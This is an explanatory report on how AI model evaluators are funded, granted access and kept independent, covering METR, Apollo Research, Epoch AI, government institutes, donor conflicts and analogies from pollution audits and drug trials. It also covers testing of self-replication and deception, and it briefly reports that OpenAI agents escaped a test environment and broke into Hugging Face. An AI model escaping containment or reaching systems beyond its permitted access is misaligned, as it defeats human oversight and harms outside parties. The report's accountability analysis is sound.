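# Contracted and Independent Evaluators of AI Models: Funding, Independence and Scope

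## What separates a contracted evaluator from an independent one?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their AI models before releasing them, and often publish part of the results in a system card, the report that comes with a new model. They also let outsiders test the models. Some of these outsiders work under a paid contract with the company whose model they test, while others get their money from universities, governments, foundations and private donors. This difference became more important in September 2026 when, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of six AI companies signed a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". How much that promise means depends on what makes an evaluator independent.

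### What an evaluation is, and why outsiders run some of them

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. If the results show that the model is very good at hacking or biology, the developer may make it decline certain requests from the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

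An early evaluation of self-replication, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), tested whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a computer. In March 2024, TIME described how the same research group ran such a test. The researchers try to give the model every advantage. They look for the prompts that bring out its best performance, give it useful tools, and train it further on skills the task requires, such as searching many files for relevant information. If the model still falls far short of the goal, they can be fairly confident that the released version, and even a slightly stronger one, would also fail. The models of early 2024 failed clearly, but this inference becomes weaker as models improve and get closer to the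 goal.

It also weakens if the tester does not try hard. A half-hearted attempt makes a model look safer than it is, and readers may have no way to tell. A developer that tests its own model therefore has the opportunity and a motive to stop early. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, made the general complaint that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

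Developers give milder reasons for inviting outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, bring their own methods, and supply expertise that the developer lacks. A paid contractor can supply expertise as well as anyone. It is less clear that hiring one addresses Chowdhury's complaint, since a company that picks and pays its evaluator may still have some influence over the findings.

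### First, second and third parties

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful public classification of evaluators, based on their relation to the developer. The first party is the developer itself, the second party is a contractor, and a third party is neither.

Bommasani and colleagues credit third parties with three strengths. Thousands of people are willing to test models, far more than any developer employs or hires. They come from a wider range of places, disciplines and backgrounds than a developer's staff, so they notice different faults. They are also independent, which the report ties to a lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. As a historical comparison, the report cites the energy industry, where companies did not fully tell policymakers or the public what they knew about their products'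 effects on the climate.

The phrase about entanglement sets two conditions, no commercial ties and no contractual ties, and an evaluator can meet one without the other. The three-way classification has no obvious place for an evaluator who takes no money from a developer but signs a confidentiality agreement with it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third party" for every outside organisation that assesses its models. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, though some decline it. In the contract excerpts it published with the post, OpenAI calls the assessor "Supplier". Under the Californian definition, an assessor who accepts the money is a second party. The words "third-party evaluation" in a system card therefore don't show that the evaluator worked unpaid.

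It is simpler to define the two groups by pay alone. A contracted researcher is someone outside the developer whom it pays to evaluate its model. An independent researcher evaluates models without pay from their developers. These definitions don't specify how free the members of either group are.

### ARC Evals, GPT-4 and Claude

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She told TIME that she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing evaluations, and that she would be more comfortable pressing for safety from outside the company. She founded ARC Evals alone that year within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. On an early version of the project's home page, the team described its work as experimental and cautioned that it had not yet completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model.

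ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and published work on them in March 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, the group announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

METR later wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that the 2023 tests were informal pilots or research collaborations, and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model, as many people had. It explained that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It added that nobody had formally expected the findings to inform the decision to release, and that it had lacked the access a proper evaluation requires.

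METR could quote OpenAI's own system card for GPT-4 on that last point. OpenAI had given ARC several early versions of the model but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), which is one of the advantages a self-replication test is supposed to provide. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach a reliable judgement.

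METR thought that secrecy, limited access and the lack of any formal role in the decision disqualified its work as an audit. It did not list payment as a reason. The companies had also given it some non-public access and computing credits, and it did not name these as a problem either.

The misunderstanding extended beyond the word "audit" to METR's relationships with the companies that brought it models before release. People in AI safety commonly believed these relationships were ongoing. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, disputed this. METR itself said that it did not yet have formal arrangements of that kind, though it wanted them.

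### The organisations that do this work

The field has grown since then but remains small. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there were a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Seven of them appear in almost every account of the subject.

METR now describes itself as a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research examines whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. It has the same assignment at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. SecureBio, another nonprofit, measures what models can do in biology, for instance with its Virology Capabilities Test.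 Irregular tests models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI counts it among its external cybersecurity testing partners.

The other two are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models and works with other governments' institutes on guidance for third-party evaluators. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

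### Four questions about independence

Payment is only part of what separates a contracted evaluator from an independent one. In their chapter on transparency, Bommasani and colleagues ask for clarity about how much time and access an outside evaluator had before release, whether the developer paid, and whether the evaluator faced limits on what it could disclose. Adding the choice of what to test gives four questions: who pays, who grants access, who sets the scope, and who approves publication.

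Developers can compensate evaluators in kind, so an evaluator that takes no money from them may still receive something of value. OpenAI lists direct payment and API credits (prepaid use of its models through a programming interface) as forms of compensation, and says that no payment depends on the result of an assessment. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units of text by which developers meter model use). In a report that NPR found, METR wrote that free use and work with non-public models both give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

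Only a model's developer can give an evaluator access before release, whether the evaluator is publicly funded or a contractor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. The depth of access also varies widely, from ordinary use of a chatbot to inspection of a model's internals.

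The developer and the evaluator both tend to influence the scope of an evaluation. OpenAI distinguishes open-ended evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods, from reviews of OpenAI's methods and from sessions in which experts try out the model and fill in surveys. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI ran the most demanding experiments itself and asked outsiders to review its methods, explaining that few others had the infrastructure to repeat the experiments. The reviewers' advice changed the experiments, but it was OpenAI that had decided to ask for a review.

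OpenAI states that it reviews and approves assessors' publications, checking them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It names METR's assessment of GPT-5 among the reports that went through this process, although METR had turned down OpenAI's money.

The table sets four kinds of evaluator against these questions.

| Evaluator | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who sets the scope? | Who approves publication? |
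|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid red-teamer | The developer | The developer | The developer, mostly | The developer |
| METR | Donors; developers add free tokens | The developer, for unreleased models; nobody, for open-weight ones | METR chooses its methods; the assignment is a matter of agreement | OpenAI, for the GPT-5 report; METR alone, for work without a company |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, for unreleased models | Institute and developer, by agreement | Depends on the agreement |
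| University group testing a public model | The university and its funders | Nobody in particular, but terms of service apply | The group | The group |

Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI reported in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries before releasing GPT-4o, and gave them successive versions of the model over several months. It listed them separately from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes. The entry on publication assumes that a paid red-teamer signs terms like those OpenAI has published for its assessors; a different contract might leave more freedom.

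METR is hard to classify because the way it gets access to models varies from one project to the next. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR accepted no compensation for any of them. Nineteen are labeled "Partnership". The other three are labeled "No company involvement" and cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen). Both developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so METR could obtain the models without permission.

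Government institutes resemble METR in that they get unreleased models by agreement with the companies that built them, although public funding removes the financial tie. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in August 2024 that the American institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, under memorandums of understanding, and would collaborate with them on evaluation.

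Of the evaluators in the table, the university group has the most freedom but the least access, since it sees only what the developer has already released. Developers can still deter some of its research. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often prohibit research into safety flaws, so a researcher who does it risks losing their account or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise by developers not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. The threat of a ban matters less with an open-weight model, which the group can download and run on its own machines.

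## Who pays for AI evaluations?

Developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards, and so pay for most of them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, matched each evaluation in 75 public system cards for frontier models (the most advanced ones) to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help to evaluate.

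Outside evaluators get most of their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers found this funding significantly more concentrated than it would be if it were allocated at random. That is a fairly weak test, because donors don't choose at random and few of them are interested in testing AI. The funding would probably look concentrated even if every donor picked the best applicant. The result also provides little evidence about whether the funders influence the work.

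The researchers call their mapping preliminary, and it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so a fee that a developer pays and neither side mentions is missing from the data. Counting evaluations also treats a quick run of a standard question set the same as an investigation that took months. Developers write the system cards, so an outside test that a developer leaves out is not counted. The 68% therefore describes only the evidence that developers present with their models, not the field as a whole.

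### What developers pay

OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors because it wants the field to be "well-funded and sustainable". Some have declined payment, which the company attributes to their "organizational philosophy". It does not say which assessors declined or how much the others received.

The assessors may not be free to disclose payments either. One of the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published requires the assessor to keep the "terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential. If those terms include the fee, the assessor cannot publish it without permission. Another excerpt ends the confidentiality duty after two years for most information, except trade secrets. Contracts like these are one reason a study of public disclosures may undercount payments by developers.

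OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the result, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with unfavourable findings has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. Anthropic said it would pay for Accenture's part directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. According to CNBC, Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to try parts of the same arrangement with their own funds. Contracted and independent researchers may therefore do similar work inside the same company.

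Some nonprofits charge developers on principle. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services "to avoid subsidizing private actors". It gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies, and puts the revenue towards its charitable work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), says in *Our funding* that, for the same reason, it charges at least as much as industry consultants do.

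When an evaluator works for a wealthy company without a fee, its donors cover a cost that the company could have met. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to report on the incident. METR said it took no payment, so its donors in effect paid for an investigation that OpenAI needed. They may consider the money well spent if the lack of a fee makes the findings more credible.

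Epoch AI is a contracted researcher on some projects and an independent one on others. Most of its funding comes from donations, but its public register of clients includes OpenAI, which commissioned the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2024/25 and an audit of its data in 2026. The register also lists Google DeepMind and xAI for model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic for a small pilot in 2024. Before taking a job, Epoch asks, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. The register does not include fees, and it may omit jobs worth less than $30,000.

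### Donations to METR

METR has turned down all money from developers. Its first large source of funds was the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR.

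The group has raised far more since then. CNBC reported that METR's latest tax filing showed $13.6 million in total contributions for 2024, and that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments made over the previous six months. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years. METR's share of the Audacious grant, for example, was larger than its total contributions for 2024. METR has clearly grown a great deal, but its annual income has not necessarily risen fivefold.

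METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also names two pooled funds, run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which combine donations from many people. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Under this contract, METR is paid by a public authority rather than a developer.

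METR has become stricter about gifts from employees of AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was open to them provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made "by or at the direction of" AI company employees. The words "at the direction of" matter because wealthy people often give through donor-advised funds, where the fund is legally the donor and the person only recommends the recipient. The rule does not mention people who own shares in an AI company but don't work there.

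Most of the money is for staff. METR explained in the earlier appeal that it needs researchers who could otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and must compete with those companies on pay. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it still struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

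AVERI, a newer nonprofit, has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), accepts API credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 to campaign for independent audits of AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI has since audited Google DeepMind, and Brundage said that it took no compensation for the work.

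### Free use of models

API credits and free tokens are in-kind (non-cash) support. Testing an AI agent on long tasks can use many tokens, so free use saves an evaluator a significant amount of money. In its earlier appeal, METR listed two kinds of free access among its "conflicting incentives": access for a specific evaluation, and ongoing access that several companies gave it for general research. The ongoing access may create more dependence, because an evaluator can build a whole research programme on it.

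Suppose that in one year an evaluator receives $10 million in donations, none of it from developers, and $4 million worth of free tokens from developers. Developers then provide 0% of its cash but 29% of its total resources ($4 million of $14 million).

The second figure depends on what the tokens are worth. The developer's list price is the easiest value to look up, but the evaluator might have bought fewer tokens if it had had to pay for them, so they may be worth less to it than that price. The developer's cost of running the model may be lower still. The table applies three possible values to the same tokens.

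| How to value the free tokens (invented figures) | Value | Developers' share of total resources |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's list price | $4 million | 29% |
| What the evaluator would have spent on tokens | $2 million | 17% |
| The developer's cost of running the model | $1 million | 9% |

The number of developers also matters. If four companies each gave tokens worth $1 million at list price, each would account for about 7% of the evaluator's resources. The evaluator could lose one and still test the others' models. A single company that gave all $4 million would have much more leverage.

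An evaluator that loses a large contract may have to lay off staff, because fees pay salaries. One that loses free tokens can keep its staff and buy tokens for any model on public sale, although in the example this would take up to 40% of its donations. It cannot buy access to an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

METR's account of its funding does not put a value on the free tokens it receives from AI developers, so readers cannot calculate how much of its total support comes from those companies. Evaluators could easily publish the number of tokens they receive from each developer and the list price. Without those figures, readers cannot distinguish between two evaluators that both truthfully say they take no money from AI companies but could depend on them to very different degrees.

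### Investors and customers

Apollo Research was first funded by donations and has since turned to investors. In June 2023, it received $1,535,480 in startup funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* also lists a grant of $2,178,700 for general support. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose.

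Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that it would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. It raised a seed round (a startup's first large investment), led by the venture firm 50Y, to build products that make AI agents safer. The first products monitor and control coding agents. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

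Because of the change, a developer could be a potential buyer of Apollo's software while Apollo tests its model. Apollo still evaluates models for frontier developers, and it is offering its products first to companies that lead in building or using AI agents. It has put its products in a separate arm of the organisation and reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders, and who are allowed to put its mission first. The first of these directors is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

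The mission directors will be a minority on Apollo's board. One of the three current seats is a mission seat, and the sixth seat will be another once the board grows to that size. Mission directors hold a third of the seats in both cases, so the other directors can outvote them unless Apollo's rules give mission directors additional powers. Apollo says it is working on further safeguards.

Vals AI has been a commercial business from early on. It builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform tasks in particular industries. The company grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC.

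LMArena, which compares models using feedback from millions of users, has raised more than any of the others. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.7 billion. It began selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025, and by December customers were using the service at a rate of more than $30 million a year. These figures come from its own press release. LMArena works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which use its evaluations to improve their models.

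Investors will put large sums into evaluation when there is a customer for it. LMArena's single funding round was more than twice the $71 million in commitments that METR raised over six months. A company that wants to know which model people prefer, or which is best at legal work, has an obvious reason to pay to find out. It is harder to find a customer for a test whose result may delay a product. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become so dependent on large AI companies for revenue that they "start rubber-stamping stuff".

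### Governments and universities

Public money reaches evaluators in several ways. The Oxford policy paper *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four routes to a new evaluation: a government can develop it, a government can work with a contractor, an outside group can develop it on a grant, or an AI company can develop it. The UK's AI Security Institute uses more than one of these routes. It tests models with its own staff, and METR lists it among its funders. Epoch AI has given paid advice to the British science ministry and the European AI Office. It prefers to make its results public but makes an exception for confidential government work.

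Public and private money can also mix before reaching a researcher. The US National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, runs a $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned article on Substack. A university group with a grant from this programme is therefore funded by both a public agency and Open Philanthropy, which also provided Apollo's initial funding.

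Grants to groups with university ties can be very small compared with METR's funding. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, granted the EvalEval Coalition $63,000 to build a public dashboard of evaluation results. The coalition has 400 members and developed a data standard that makes these results comparable across models. The University of Edinburgh, the research group EleutherAI and the company Hugging Face host the coalition, so its ties are partly commercial. Universities can also be investors. The University of California's investment office was one of two lead investors in LMArena's $150 million round.

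Small grants usually pay for a single project. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that project funding in Africa can produce good individual evaluations, such as those by Sunbird and Lelapa. But when a developer updates its model, someone has to test it again, and a team that dissolved at the end of its grant cannot do so. Of the African bodies in the paper, only Kenya's AI safety institute has both a permanent team and a mandate of several years, and even there the public record shows no dedicated computing power. The paper recommends that donors fund institutions, and developers grant access, for several years at a time.

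### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient Giving advises on where philanthropic money should go, and most of its funds come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research comes through Coefficient Giving. This estimate needs some caution because the article describes the same $336 million total once as grants for AI safety since 2017 and once as grants for all causes since 2011. The second description is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that Coefficient Giving expects to grant around $1 billion in 2026 alone.

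Individual organisations can depend on a single donor far more than the average organisation does. Epoch AI lists its donations of $70,000 or more, and those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of this, or 96%, including one grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Its share of Epoch's total income must be somewhat lower, because the list excludes small gifts and gives no figures for contracts. Epoch can publish an unwelcome result about any one corporate client without risking much of its income, but it would have to shrink dramatically if Coefficient Giving stopped funding it.

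FAR.AI has a broader range of funders. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. Two of these three are also on METR's list of donors, so an evaluator with several funders can still rely on much the same small group as other evaluators.

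Grant income can be very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that revenue at Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Redwood may have received several years of funding at once, since $10 million would cover more than three years of spending at the 2024 rate. The tax filing does not name the donors, so it is not possible to tell from it whether they stopped giving or had already paid for later years. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, calls philanthropic support for the field "unpredictable and insufficient".

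Dependence on a few donors affects new groups most. Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million request from the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation. He later wrote that there is "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". As a rejected applicant he is not neutral, but Coefficient Giving has made a similar point in a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders".

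### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Some of these donors also have financial or personal ties to a developer. In September 2026, the Substack writer Kevin Bass called for a Congressional investigation in a post that received nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these organisations support METR, and that METR therefore has a conflict of interest when it evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos summarised the post in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking whether its claims were true.

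The evidence is stronger for some parts of the claim than for others, but the shares do exist. Protos, citing Forbes, reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and that it was worth about $500 million by that November. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth more than $7 billion.

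Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, added that they did not literally go to his organisation. Even if both replies are correct, a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when they rise, so its grantees may benefit from Anthropic's success. This gives an evaluator a weaker incentive to favour Anthropic than a fee from the company would, particularly because a single report is unlikely to change the company's value much.

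The connection to METR is the weakest part of the claim. METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its donors, although its list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds without identifying their donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and that METR later deliberately diversified its funding. Bass's argument would apply more directly to Epoch AI or FAR.AI, which both name Coefficient Giving as a major funder.

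There is a clearer link between METR's donors and an Anthropic investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and sits on its board as an observer, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its sources of support. METR does not say how much it received this way. If the amount was small, the link may matter little, so a list of names without figures is of limited use for judging a conflict of interest.

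Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its methods. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score three times. The article takes the downgrades as a sign that the ratings do not simply favor Anthropic, but argues that SaferAI should still publish a conflict-of-interest policy, which it has not done.

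The personal ties concern Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that his position had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but also no mechanism that would prevent such influence.

More money connected to Anthropic may soon reach the field. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, up to $37.8 billion by the article's projection. They named no recipients. METR could not accept a gift from them while they work at Anthropic, and AVERI refuses cash from executives. If the founders give to a foundation whose staff choose the grantees, neither rule's wording makes clear whether a grant from it still counts as the founders' money.

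## Does payment by the developer change what evaluators find?

Studies from other fields suggest that people who take money from the company they assess tend to report what suits it. There is almost no direct evidence either way for AI. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that randomly assigns whether the developer pays. Simple comparisons of contracted and independent researchers don't help much, because the two groups usually test different things. If a contractor finds no fault with a model's biology safeguards and a nonprofit finds that the same model deceives its users, the difference may have nothing to do with money.

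A proper test would give two groups of evaluators the same version of a model, the same access and the same amount of time. The developer would pay one group, chosen at random, and both groups would have to publish their findings. Developers would need to agree to this, and the sample would be small because there are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide.

### How payment could affect a result

The hope of another contract gives an evaluator a reason to judge its client leniently, especially if that client provides most of its income. A Tech Policy Press article describes two related ties: owning shares in a developer and the prospect of a job there. Some evaluators used to work at AI companies and may still own shares in them, because employees usually have to wait before they can sell. The article gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron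 while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

The developer can also influence the result by choosing the evaluator. If some evaluators try harder than others to make a model misbehave, a developer that hires a less persistent one will get a milder report, even when every evaluator is honest.

Payment may affect the wording of a report without changing its data. If a model disobeys an instruction in 5 of 100 runs, the evaluator can write that it "rarely" disobeys or that it disobeys in one of every 20 runs. Both are true, but they leave different impressions.

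Finally, an unwelcome result may go unpublished because the developer has a contractual right to approve the report or because the evaluator decides not to push for publication.

An evaluator that refuses payment no longer needs the next fee, but the developer may still control its access and its publications.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits and reports to the regulator. The regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports, but before the experiment the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for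 an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half of 473 factories, which they picked at random. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

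- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
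- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at a sample of factories under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. The figures were most striking for particulates (dust and soot from the boilers), where auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit and the back-checks found 41%. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

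Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit.

The improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories under the new system. When Duflo and colleagues limited this comparison to the smaller set of readings with back-checks, the difference was in the same direction but less certain.

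Factories in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the control group, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

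### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

All four changes were made together because there were too few factories to test each one separately. Auditors may have become more truthful because the factory no longer paid them, because it could no longer choose them, because someone might check their work, or because accuracy earned them more. The new fee was also almost twice the usual price, so part of the improvement may come from paying enough for a real audit, no matter who pays.

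There is some non-experimental evidence on the individual parts. Reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own if nothing else changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A central pool would achieve little if factories could still pick a lenient auditor, and back-checks alone would still give auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

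Credit ratings offer a closer comparison on the question of payment. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with the hope of repeat business affecting judgement, but the companies that bring in more business may also differ in other ways.

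Under Gujarat's old audit system, as in a contracted AI evaluation, the client chose the evaluator, paid it and received the report. But the Gujarat auditors were selling a cheap document that the regulator hardly read. AI evaluators publish under their own names for expert readers, and a fabricated result could ruin them, so they seem much less likely to invent results outright.

Subtler bias may be harder to catch in AI evaluations than in Gujarat's pollution audits, where a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment. A half-hearted AI evaluation and a thorough one can both conclude "we found no dangerous capability", and another evaluator can tell them apart only by repeating the work.

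The behaviour of the 15 firms is more relevant to AI than the 80% figure. They had the same staff and expertise under both systems, yet they reported different things when the terms changed. Applying the 80% figure to AI would be a mistake, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors.

### Industry-sponsored medical studies

Medicine has far more data than pollution auditing, but most of it is observational. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by funding source. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

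The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that sponsored and other studies reached the outcome equally often. If 50 of 100 other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored studies did.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
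| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms is so wide that sponsored studies could be more or less favourable. Another 19 papers looked at how large the reported benefits were, but they presented their data too differently for the reviewers to combine.

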